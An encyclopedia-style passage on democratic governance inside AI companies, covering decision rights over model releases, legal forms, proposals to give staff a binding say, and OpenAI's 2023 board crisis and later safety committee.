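# Democratic governance inside AI companies, research labs and communities

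## Who decides in an AI organisation

Democratic governance inside an AI organisation is any arrangement that gives its members an equal say at an essential stage of decisions such as what to research, release, sell or stop. Members may be employees, volunteers or the co-owners of a cooperative. The idea is part of a longer debate over workplace democracy, in which workers or their elected representatives share control of their organisation. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, mostly leave final decisions to executives and boards. OpenAI and Anthropic have added governing bodies above or alongside their shareholders, and some research groups let volunteers help run their projects. These decisions can also affect people outside the workplace. OpenAI's stated mission, for instance, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested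 term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity.

### One release, four steps

A decision right is the recognised authority to propose, approve, carry out or block a given kind of decision. Take the decision to release a new model. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided any such decision into four steps:

- **Initiation:** someone draws up a proposal. A research or product lead suggests releasing the model.
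- **Ratification:** someone chooses which proposals go ahead. An executive approves the release.
- **Implementation:** someone carries it out. Engineers put the model on servers and sales staff find customers.
- **Monitoring:** someone measures how the deciders performed and rewards them accordingly. The board looks at revenue and accidents, then sets the executive's pay or finds a new executive.

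The two economists called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argued that where managers do not bear most of the financial effects of their decisions, an organisation survives by giving decision management and decision control to different people. This separation protects whoever bears the profit or loss, which in a large company means the shareholders. In this theory, employees accept an agreed payment in exchange for working in the shareholders' interests. The theory does not consider harm to outsiders, which is the main worry about releasing a dangerous model.

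*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of release options. A developer can keep a model private, release it in stages, offer access through an interface it controls, or publish the model for anyone to download and alter. Publication is irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. Monitoring then comes too late to stop the harm, so the organisation has nearly all its control at ratification, when it decides whether to approve the release.

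Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. The Safety Advisory Group has limited power because company leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and may decide without it. The framework gives employees no vote, but those outside these bodies may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and may report suspected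 breaches of the policy.

Frontier AI safety policies are common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The right to change the policy matters as much as the right to apply it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and leadership again decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and European law, has a longer list of people who may propose amendments, which includes the general counsel and the heads of safety and security but not ordinary staff.

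A rule only weakly restrains executives who can rewrite it, and a model called Astra put this arrangement under strain in 2026. The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until the company had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, after Astra neared the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, acknowledged that the company had paused some training and testing and was adding safeguards. But it objected that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August and was preparing to release Astra before it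 had written the new standards into the framework.

### Legal forms

An organisation's legal form settles who can replace the people at the top.

**Company.** Shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors hire, pay and dismiss the executives. Shareholders also vote on matters such as mergers and issuing new stock. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. The election can be a formality. Fama and Jensen observed that managers nominate the outside directors when a company's internal controls work well. Employees as such have no vote unless a charter or law gives them one. Codetermination laws, for example, let workers elect some directors or a works council.

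In a nonprofit, nobody is entitled to the surplus, and no outsider can take control by buying shares. Sitting directors often choose new ones. Directors owe their duties to the organisation and its charitable purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general can enforce those duties. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they let it restructure. Staff and beneficiaries normally don't elect anyone, so they can have as little say as they would in any company.

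A **public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Shareholders normally elect the directors. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, so the public that the company is meant to benefit cannot. A company's charter can give someone else the power to appoint directors. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of its public benefit corporation, and on safety and security those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission.

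In a trust, trustees hold property or powers and must use them for the trust's purpose or its named beneficiaries. The founding document specifies who picks the trustees, and it may let them pick their own successors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

In a **cooperative**, members own the organisation and elect its board, typically with one vote each no matter how much capital they put in. The members are workers in a worker cooperative and customers in a consumer cooperative. Directors owe their duties to the cooperative and depend on its members for re-election. Large law and accounting partnerships come close to this model, since the partners elect a managing committee from among themselves, though junior lawyers and clerks have no say in it.

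**Informal collective.** A group that meets on a chat server and shares code may have no legal existence. The founders, or whoever holds the passwords and the computing budget, often make the decisions. No law requires them to hold elections, and their duties come from general law and any promises they have made. To employ people or hold money in its own name, the group usually has to register in one of the other forms or find a host organisation.

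### What makes a decision democratic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Democracy* defines democracy as collective decision-making with "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". The decision must be meant to bind the whole group, which may be a firm or a voluntary association as well as a state. Equality may be limited, as when each person has one vote for a representative, or may extend to the discussion and alliance-building before the vote. The definition does not imply that democracy is desirable in a given setting.

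A company can count as democratic without a staff ballot on each release if, for example, its staff elect, with equal votes, the directors who can overrule the chief executive. A staff ballot on the model's name would not qualify, because choosing the name is not the essential stage in deciding on the release.

Several practices resemble democratic governance without meeting the definition. In a consultation, members give their views but someone else decides. Staff share ownership gives workers votes in proportion to their shares, so if the 100 people at a firm own all its stock and the founder holds 51 per cent, the founder wins every ordinary vote. Companies have also asked the public how a model should behave. Anthropic invited a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for its models, then edited the results, trained a research model on them and used one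 of the principles in a model it released. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rated that exercise as only informing the company. It also consulted the public about a model's conduct, so it did not change the staff's role in Anthropic's decisions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "democratic governance" in another sense, to mean rules that governments make for AI companies.

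Between no say and an equal say lie several degrees of participation.

| Degree | What a member can do about a proposed release | What the decider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Learn the test results and the reasons for the decision | Ignore any reaction |
| Consulted | Give an opinion beforehand | Hear the opinion and overrule it |
| Represented | Elect someone to the body that decides | Outvote that person |
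| Holding a veto | Stop the release | Come back with a different proposal |
| Holding an equal vote | Approve or reject it on the same terms as everyone else | Cast one vote |

OpenAI's employees are at the first degree in release decisions and also have a channel for complaints. The Safety Advisory Group is at the second. OpenAI proposed vetoes in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its early guidelines on the safety documentation it wants before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers should review each safety case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. That spreads control among executives, but it would be a step towards democracy only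 if the staff chose the people who hold the vetoes.

The table leaves out who can call a vote. A chief executive who honours every staff ballot, but holds one only when the result looks safe, gives up little power. Ovadya and colleagues account for this in their scale, which measures how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. At the lower levels, the process informs the authority, or produces a decision that stands unless the authority vetoes it under rules fixed in advance. At the higher levels, the results first become binding, then set conditions trigger the process automatically, and finally the participants control the rules of the process itself. A process can have a lot of power without being representative. Meta's Oversight Board reaches the second-highest level because it regularly makes binding decisions on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to be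 democratically representative.

### Power on paper and in practice

Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and impose a consequence. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as IT之家 reported them, the senior managers in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. Their superiors can judge them and cut their pay, but the engineers below them cannot. Accountability also fails when those judging lack information. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had never published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the safety committee's right of approval extends.

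Formal power is what a charter, contract or law lets someone decide, while practical power is what that person can bring about through leverage, such as a threat to leave. People often have more of one than the other. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its questions and requests for data had ended up delaying one many other times. In those cases, a formal right to ask questions worked as a temporary veto. Formal power can also exceed practical power. A right to review safety decisions is of little use without people to do the reviewing, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has any staff of its own.

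Workers without formal rights can still argue for change from inside or leave, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A believable threat to leave can make managers listen, but easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most may be the first to go. Fama and Jensen described an extreme case in savings institutions that belong to their depositors. Depositors who dislike the management can withdraw their money, and few take any interest in the board. At two such institutions, a total of four depositors attended the annual meetings in more than a decade. Exit works there because it takes assets out of the managers' control. An AI researcher who resigns takes away skill and knowledge, which may be scarce, but the trained models and the computers stay with the company.

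These distinctions raise four questions about any AI organisation. The first is who decides at each of the four steps, and who decides the rules themselves. The second, known as the boundary problem, is who counts as a member. The answer may leave out contractors, users or people whom a release could harm. The third is who can impose consequences on the decision-makers, and whether those people know enough to use that power. The fourth is which goals the arrangement helps or hinders, from next quarter's product to safety research that may take a decade to produce results.

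## The proposal to give staff a share of control

An engineer at OpenAI can ask for a summary of a model's safety tests but has no vote on whether to release the model. Several political theorists think such staff should have a binding say, usually through representatives they elect. Some of their arguments apply to any employer, while others depend on what is unusual about building AI.

### The company as a small state

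The broadest argument compares companies with states. Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras defended the comparison in *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (2016). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who hold lasting authority over others, and whose decisions bear on those others' basic interests, should answer to them.
2. Managers hold authority of this kind over employees.
3. Managers should therefore answer to employees, as a government answers to its citizens.

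The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied the second premise. They held that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna, in that neither side has authority over the other and either can end the dealings. González-Ricoy (2021) answers in *Little Republics* that the two sides have unequal power, because a manager who dismisses an employee stays in the firm, whereas an employee can "fire" a manager only by resigning.

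Some critics reject the comparison between firms and states because managers cannot imprison anyone. But governments also act without forcing anybody, for instance when they issue a public apology, and González-Ricoy thinks voters should control those acts too. Dismissal is also a serious threat, because it can bring poverty, depression and lasting damage to a career.

A harder objection to answer is that employees can leave a firm more easily than citizens can leave a country. Employees choose an employer, sign a contract and can resign, while most people never choose their country. González-Ricoy replies that moving to another town is also much easier than emigrating, yet this does little to weaken the case for holding a mayor to account, because the town's policies affect people's basic interests for as long as they stay. Consent may be enough to justify a boxing match, which is soon over,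 but a job can last for decades.

This reply works less well for star AI researchers. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary from the start of Donald Trump's second term, put standout researchers' pay at $5 million or more a year and said companies were desperate to keep them. González-Ricoy (2014), in *The Republican Case for Workplace Democracy*, conceded that people with scarce skills may be safe from arbitrary treatment without a vote, just as Warren Buffett may not need one to influence politics. Most workers lack that protection, just as most French people still needed elections even though the actor Gérard Depardieu could easily leave France after he got Russian citizenship in 2013. By this reasoning, a frontier company's support staff have a stronger claim to a vote than its best-known scientists.

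The comparison also supports only a presumption in favour of democracy at work, which other considerations, most obviously efficiency, could outweigh. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because giving orders is cheaper than negotiating a new contract whenever a machine breaks down. Checks on managers could bring back some of the cost of negotiating. González-Ricoy responds that many checks cost nothing or even help a firm economically, and that efficiency does not automatically override justice.

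### Staff who depend on their managers

An employee with a considerate manager still depends on that manager's goodwill. Republican political theorists, who are concerned with freedom from other people's arbitrary power, call this domination. One person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if they never use that power.

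González-Ricoy starts from the fact that no employment contract can cover every eventuality. The employer keeps the final say over whatever the contract leaves open, such as who gets promoted or where the company invests. Managers dominate employees if they can use this power without considering employees' interests. Giving employees a binding vote would force managers to consider those interests.

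William Chan applies the idea to AI companies in *The Boundary Problem of Democratising AI in the Workplace* (2026), an article from Cambridge University Press. Chan, who leads a course on AI and democratic values at Cambridge according to Cambridge Advance Online's *Dr William Chan*, focuses on employees who raise ethical objections. These employees need their salaries, and the executives who hear their objections often care more about profit, so the executives can overrule them or get rid of them with few consequences for themselves. Chan cites a 2023 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that many of the biggest technology companies were calling for democratic AI while making mass redundancies in their responsible-AI teams. On this view, executives already know what they ought to do but lack a reason to do it, and putting members of the public on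 an advisory panel would change little because executives who ignore their own experts can ignore outsiders too.

Richard Dagger, another republican theorist, thinks regulation can restrain managers well enough to protect these employees without giving them a vote. González-Ricoy compares a firm under such rules to a monarchy like Bismarck's, in which people have constitutional rights but no real control over the king's decisions. Managers will always have a lot of discretion, because legislators cannot foresee every order a manager might give and some flexibility is useful.

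That answers Dagger on the treatment of workers, but it does less for the public. Under the republican argument, managers must respect employees' interests, and releasing a risky model may serve those interests very well. Chan must also assume that staff with more power would side with colleagues who raise ethical objections, but an ethics team of 20 in a company of 3,000 could lose a staff vote as easily as an argument with the chief executive.

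### What staff know

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, argues that AI workers should have a share of control because of what they know. Regulators who made cars safer were dealing with a familiar object that had a specific use, but the abilities and uses of AI systems keep changing while people build them. Staff learn of these changes early, while regulators learn of them late and then tend either to stifle useful work or to defer to the companies. If society wants the staff's judgement to shape the technology, they need power inside the company when it makes its choices. Legal protection for whistleblowers comes too late for that, and companies can weaken it with generous severance deals and confidentiality agreements. The Brookings piece similarly argues that the people closest to the technology know which fixes might help and which would backfire.

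Employees' knowledge is a stronger reason to consult them than to give them a vote. A government can consult epidemiologists without letting them set the health budget, and a board can ask engineers for a risk assessment without letting them decide whether to release a model. Skill at training models also does not make someone good at running a company. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) answers this point about expertise by comparing companies with states. It argues that if citizens may elect a government without being able to run a ministry, employees may elect directors without being able to run a company.

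Ferreras wants staff opinion to have a real effect on decisions, which consultation cannot guarantee. Whether staff need a vote depends on why boards make bad decisions. If a board lacks information, it can ask staff for it, but if it has the information and prefers the revenue, it will change course only if someone can stop it. The knowledge argument therefore supports a veto only when combined with Chan's claim about executives' motives.

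### Employees and everyone else

Any plan to share control runs into the boundary problem of who counts as a member. Chan considers four answers from democratic theory.

The all-affected principle gives an equal say to everyone whose interests a decision actually affects. People use AI models across borders, so the principle could include much of the world, which Chan calls practically impossible. The all-subjected principle is narrower and includes only people whom a decision-making body can force to obey. Someone who chooses to use a chatbot is affected by its design but not subjected to it. But if the state required citizens to record their health in an AI app each week during a pandemic and prosecuted those who refused, citizens would be subjected and would have a claim to a say over the app.

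Solidarity is a third consideration, because people who share a history, a culture or values may listen to one another, whereas strangers may vote only for their own interests. According to Chan, a more varied group may also make better decisions, and taking part may teach people about AI and create solidarity among them.

Employees do well by most of these standards. They must follow instructions or risk their jobs, and they tend to share a working culture. The only standard outsiders clearly meet is the all-affected principle. Chan doubts that giving them equal votes would add much, since they can learn about AI elsewhere and a company can hear their views without a ballot. Proposals to include outsiders therefore face a dilemma. Companies already get some outside input when they let customers test a product before launch, but giving outsiders equal authority requires a reason to grant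 them the standing of members.

Suppose a bank uses an AI company's model to screen loan applications, and the model wrongly rejects a woman who has never heard of the company. The error clearly affects her, but the company doesn't give her orders and she doesn't work alongside its staff. Her experience could help engineers find the fault, though a complaint might be as useful to them as a vote. Chan's reasoning would give the engineers a vote but give her at most a hearing.

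Giving the engineer a vote but not the loan applicant is uncomfortable, because the engineer can resign while the applicant had no chance to opt out. Chan illustrates how far the all-affected principle stretches with a person who uses a tool voluntarily, which the applicant did not do. Solidarity counts against her partly because nobody has let her take part. A better reason for leaving her out of a staff vote is that she may have other remedies, such as voting for legislators who regulate lending or suing the bank. Those remedies are of little use to someone whose government has no authority over the company. Jacobin (2026) starts with who is affected by AI, and how deeply, before considering what engineers want.

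It is also unclear who should count as an employee. In *Democratizing the Corporation*, Ferreras (2023) proposes giving a vote to everyone who invests labour in a firm, whatever their contract says. That includes subcontractors whose work goes entirely to one company, so people who label data for a single AI developer would qualify. Workers with many clients would each need a "home company" where they could vote. Users might also qualify where they supply the content that makes a platform valuable, as on Facebook. Customers and neighbours would not get a vote, because the firm does not govern them. Ferreras expects the state to protect their interests, and thinks staff would often speak for them too, since staff meet the customers and usually live nearby.

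### What staff could decide or block

Ferreras's two-chamber design is the most ambitious. It rests on a distinction between the corporation, a legal vehicle for organising capital, and the firm, which also needs labour. Shareholders own shares, but in law nobody owns the corporation. If a company fails, shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares, while workers may have to move house or retrain, and can end up in debt. Ferreras sees a precedent in Britain, where the House of Commons came to share power with the landowners in the House of Lords.

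The present board would become a chamber for investors, and workers would elect a second chamber with one vote each. The two chambers would meet together about once a month but count their votes separately. They would appoint the top executives, who would then submit a management plan covering strategy, wages, employment and the return to investors. The plan and every later decision would need more than half the votes in each chamber. A vote of no confidence could force the executives to rewrite the plan or face replacement.

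Counting the two groups' votes separately gives staff more power than they have on a German supervisory board. In a large German company, shareholders and employees have equal numbers on that board, but the shareholders' side picks the chair, who breaks ties. With ten members on each side, the shareholders can win without a single employee vote. In a firm with two chambers, they would need the votes of six out of ten staff representatives. Ferreras also offers AI companies a simpler version, the "dual majority board", which grew out of work with Julie Battilana. Both groups would sit on one board, and decisions would need a majority of each.

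*Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* identifies two weaknesses in the plan. The chambers may reach a stalemate, and it becomes unclear what counts as good management once shareholders' returns stop being the overriding aim. Ferreras expects economic pressure to break most deadlocks, because a company that stops working soon hurts both its investors and its staff, whereas members of the US Congress still draw their salaries when they cannot agree. If a model is dangerous, staff may want a stalemate, since the company could not release the model without agreement. They would have a harder time withdrawing a model already on sale, because the executives would control much of the agenda and the chambers would mainly approve or reject what came before them.

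**Smaller changes.** The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, suggests that companies that train and deploy frontier models give worker-run committees a part in decisions that managers now make alone. These committees would include support staff as well as elite engineers. *Shared Code* also cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm that created a class of employee shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. If everyone else held ordinary shares, employees could outvote them with just over 9 per cent of the stock.

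Other options give power to people outside the company. A rotating council of experts and members of the public could make binding or advisory decisions on the most contentious questions, and might hold a board seat. Juries of specialists could score how serious a model's test results are. An outside organisation could hold a "golden share", which would let it stop the company if it breached its mission in specific ways. A trust could own the company and reserve some board seats for employees. According to the proposal, a trust normally needs a company with positive cash flow, which frontier laboratories generally lacked at the time, and powerful shareholders may resist a trust that is introduced late.

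The Brookings article discusses how differently a chief executive's dismissal might unfold if AI staff had persuaded their leaders to let them elect a board member. OpenAI's staff had no such seat in 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back. The article also suggests works councils that would advise executives. These changes are modest. A staff director would see board papers and could argue before a decision, but the other directors could outvote them every time.

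| Design | What staff could decide about a release | What staff could block |
|---|---|---|
| Ferreras: two chambers | Approve it jointly with investors, and help choose the executives who propose it | Any release, if most staff representatives vote against it |
| Collective Intelligence Project: worker committees | Whatever the company lets the committee decide | Only what its mandate covers |
| Collective Intelligence Project: ten-vote shares | Elect directors, in proportion to their shares | Nothing directly, though directors they elect could stop a release |
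| Brookings: one staff director | Cast one vote, if the matter reaches the board | Nothing, unless other directors agree |
| Brookings: advisory works council | Give executives advice | Nothing |

Only the two-chamber firm and the dual majority board guarantee staff a veto. Ten-vote shares could eventually give staff control of the board, but most of that control would go to the employees with the most stock.

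### Profit, disagreement and the state

Those employees may be especially unlikely to vote to delay a launch. An engineer with most of their savings in one company's shares can have more to gain or lose from a launch than an investor who holds a hundred different stocks. The Collective Intelligence Project admits that staff cannot always be relied on to act in the public interest when a small elite stands to gain so much. The Brookings article is more hopeful and argues that staff have less reason than their leaders to maximise the share price at all costs. That may be true of a typical employee compared with a founder, but it is harder to believe of researchers on the salaries it describes.

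For Chan, the most challenging objection to workplace democracy is that people who share power and profits may grow more attached to the company's success, and that a firm that owes its success to rapid innovation may attract staff who value speed over safety. If they all backed a harmful product, their vote would lend it legitimacy. Chan answers that the wider public must be able to restrain such staff through democratic institutions, and does not claim that workplace democracy would make them behave better. This is a large concession, because the case for staff control began with the hope that it would make companies more ethical. Counting each person's vote equally and including contractors without shares would reduce the influence of the richest employees, but a majority could still prefer a higher share price.

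Disagreement among staff is another problem. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that making decisions together becomes harder when the members of a firm want different things. Investors mostly want the same thing, a higher return. Workers may disagree about pay, job security and which departments should grow, and they spend time bargaining or end up with decisions that serve one faction. Hansmann thought this helped to explain why worker ownership is rare in large companies and does best among people with similar jobs, such as partners in a law firm. A frontier AI company is a poor fit for worker ownership because its safety researchers and product teams may want the same computers for different purposes, and its support staff may care more about pay than about how the computers are used.

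Ferreras also expects staff to have less uniform interests than investors, and relies on trade unions to train candidates, bring differences into the open and work out common positions, as parties do in a parliament. A company without a union would first have to set up another way to do this. Electing representatives reduces some of the burden of making decisions together, since staff would not vote on every use of a computing cluster and executives would still run the company between meetings. The remaining burden would fall mainly on large decisions, where debate may be worthwhile.

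*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Himmelreich argues that these decisions do not need that kind of legitimation, and that wider participation would duplicate existing institutions, consume resources in ways that lead to injustice, create its own moral blind spots and fail to remedy the wrongs that inspire it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. His main target is public participation, so his objections apply most directly to citizens' councils and juries, but the objection about duplication also applies to staff vetoes. If an elected legislature has already decided which models are too dangerous to release, there needs to be a good reason to give a few thousand well-paid employees a second veto.

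*The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, by Erman and Furendal, supports that view. Citizens of the European Union authorise its parliament by electing it, but nobody has authorised technology companies to decide policy on the public's behalf. A company can still promote democratic values such as transparency. A staff election would not give it authority to decide policy for the public, since staff can authorise representatives only for themselves.

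Others question such a firm division between states and firms. In *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann and colleagues identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks. Ferreras argues that government regulation is not enough, because officials learn about new systems much later than the people who build them. Until the law covers those systems, someone inside the company will decide which ones to release.

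Chan wants both staff and state control, partly because staff might put profit first. Companies are also unlikely to give up power voluntarily, Chan argues, so governments may have to make them share it or penalise executives whose AI practices fall short. Chan would also give citizens a say, through their elected institutions, in how far workplace democracy goes. In Chan's view, state control largely avoids the boundary problem, because its main difficulties are technology companies' political influence and the weakness of the institutions that oversee them, and adding more voters would fix neither. The case for state control therefore depends heavily on the government. The socialist magazine Jacobin rejects nationalisation on its own because it believes this would deepen AI's worst harms under the current US administration.

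## OpenAI's board, the staff letter of 2023 and the new structure

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees had none of the powers these proposals would give them, such as electing directors or vetoing decisions. Yet their threat to leave helped overturn the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, within five days.

### A board with a mission and no voters

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capitalists usually take board seats at a start-up and often hold most of the shareholders' votes. OpenAI's investors had no such power. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in early 2023 but could not elect any directors, and neither could the staff.

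The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no equity in OpenAI, so they would lose no money by turning down profit for the sake of the mission. Nobody could vote them out, though a state attorney general could take them to court for neglecting the mission.

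### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November four directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Brockman, no manager besides Murati had known about the dismissal in advance.

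By Saturday investors and employees were pushing for Altman's return, and news reports suggested that the board was willing. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati pushed for it too. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. An open letter to OpenAI's board began circulating the same day. Around 500 employees, including several executives, signed it at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the count had reached 747 out of 770 by the end of the day. In a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the Associated Press said it could not confirm that every signature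 came from an employee.

The signatories wrote that they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft, and then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their terms. The directors had to reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors, and then all resign. For the new directors, the signatories suggested Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. They also alleged that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. By then Sutskever had changed sides and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company, which left three directors holding out.

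Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Brockman came back as president. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. The staff had won most of what they asked for, though D'Angelo stayed and Hurd did not join. Altman and Brockman had no seats on the new board at first, but Altman had regained his by May 2024.

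### Why the board lost

The board had the right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone work for his successor. Staff who resign normally lose access to their employer's computing power, but Microsoft supplied OpenAI's and could offer the same resources to a new team.

Microsoft also made it easier for staff to act together. An employee who quits alone loses a salary and colleagues, and the company carries on. According to the letter's text in Fortune (2023), Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had positions for all of them. If nearly everyone moved at once, each person would still have a salary and the same colleagues. The offer gave leverage even to support staff, whose skills other companies were less likely to compete for. Nobody knows how many would have gone, since the board gave way before anyone had to choose.

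*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the defeat to a design flaw. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure, which they say comes through shareholders. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company, planning to raise its profits by polluting. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because one small holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who expect such a bid start polluting first to keep their jobs. The usual remedy is to shift power from shareholders to the board.

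OpenAI had adopted a strong version of that remedy, but the pressure came from employees and business partners with large stakes in its future profits, whom the Harvard chapter calls "superstakeholders". AI companies depend on such groups unusually heavily because skilled researchers are scarce and only a few large firms can supply enough computing power. The chapter predicts similar trouble at Anthropic, whose trust also restrains shareholders more than staff or suppliers.

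Many OpenAI employees had a financial reason to worry that week. They held stakes in the for-profit subsidiary, and the company was preparing to let them sell part of those stakes to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A collapse would almost certainly have ended the sale.

The directors made their position worse by keeping quiet. The signatories complained that the board had never produced evidence for its allegations. Shear, whom the board had just chosen, threatened to resign unless it gave him evidence. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas attribute the board's defeat partly to its lack of legitimacy, which they take to mean the authority to issue binding orders. They consider giving reasons a basic form of accountability for decision-makers, and the board gave no adequate reasons to its staff or the public. They propose making AI companies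 answer to citizens' assemblies.

Better reasons would have helped the board persuade undecided employees. But they would not have changed Microsoft's offer or the value of anyone's shares, so an explanation alone probably could not have saved the board.

### A democratic correction, or a defence of shares

On a sympathetic reading of the letter, staff corrected an unaccountable board. Four people made a decision that put 770 jobs at risk and would not explain it, and 97 per cent of the workforce objected. The board's power was close to what republican theorists call arbitrary, and the staff forced the board to take employees' interests into account. The signatories also appealed to OpenAI's mission, which they said the board had undermined. They wrote that the board lacked the competence to oversee the company, and they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

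A less flattering reading is that employees were protecting their shares and that colleagues pressured those with doubts to sign. Murati and other senior managers were among the first signatories. Within hours the number of signatures rose from about 500 to more than 700, while staff posted the same slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", on social media. The research scientist Noam Brown said that everyone at the company was united. An employee who privately agreed with the board would have had to decline to sign a letter that their managers and nearly all their colleagues had signed.

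We would expect a huge majority on either reading, so the 97 per cent does little to decide between them. An engineer can think the directors incompetent and also want to sell shares at a good price. It would help to know whether employees with little equity signed as readily as those with a lot, but a count of signatures cannot show that. The terms of the letter are more informative. The signatories asked for different directors, but not for a staff seat on the board, a vote on future dismissals or even a right to hear the board's reasons next time. When they got new directors, they went back to having no formal say.

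The letter also falls short of a fair vote in several ways.

A secret ballot protects people from pressure by their employer and by each other. With the 2023 staff letter, managers and colleagues could see who had signed and whose names were missing.

The board had told staff little, which was its own fault. Employees knew Altman from working with him, but they could not judge the accusation that he had been dishonest with the board without learning what he had told it.

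The letter gave staff a poor choice of alternatives because it tied Altman's return to the departure of every director. Someone who wanted a new board and an investigation before deciding on Altman had no way to express that. The 23 people who did not sign may have supported the board, disliked the wording or been on holiday.

The episode is better described as a successful revolt than as democratic governance. A proper ballot would have asked about Altman and the directors separately, after each side had put its case, and someone independent would have counted the votes. That would have taken longer than a weekend, and a company losing its staff and investors might not have had the time. The letter gave each employee one signature, whatever their rank, but the executives did the bargaining. They had urged the directors to resign and had worked with them "around the clock" on a compromise,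 according to the letter's text in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Staff never voted on the final deal.

### The recapitalisation of 2025

In May 2024 the new board created the Safety and Security Committee. At first it could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). That September, a board resolution authorised it to oversee how the company develops and releases models.

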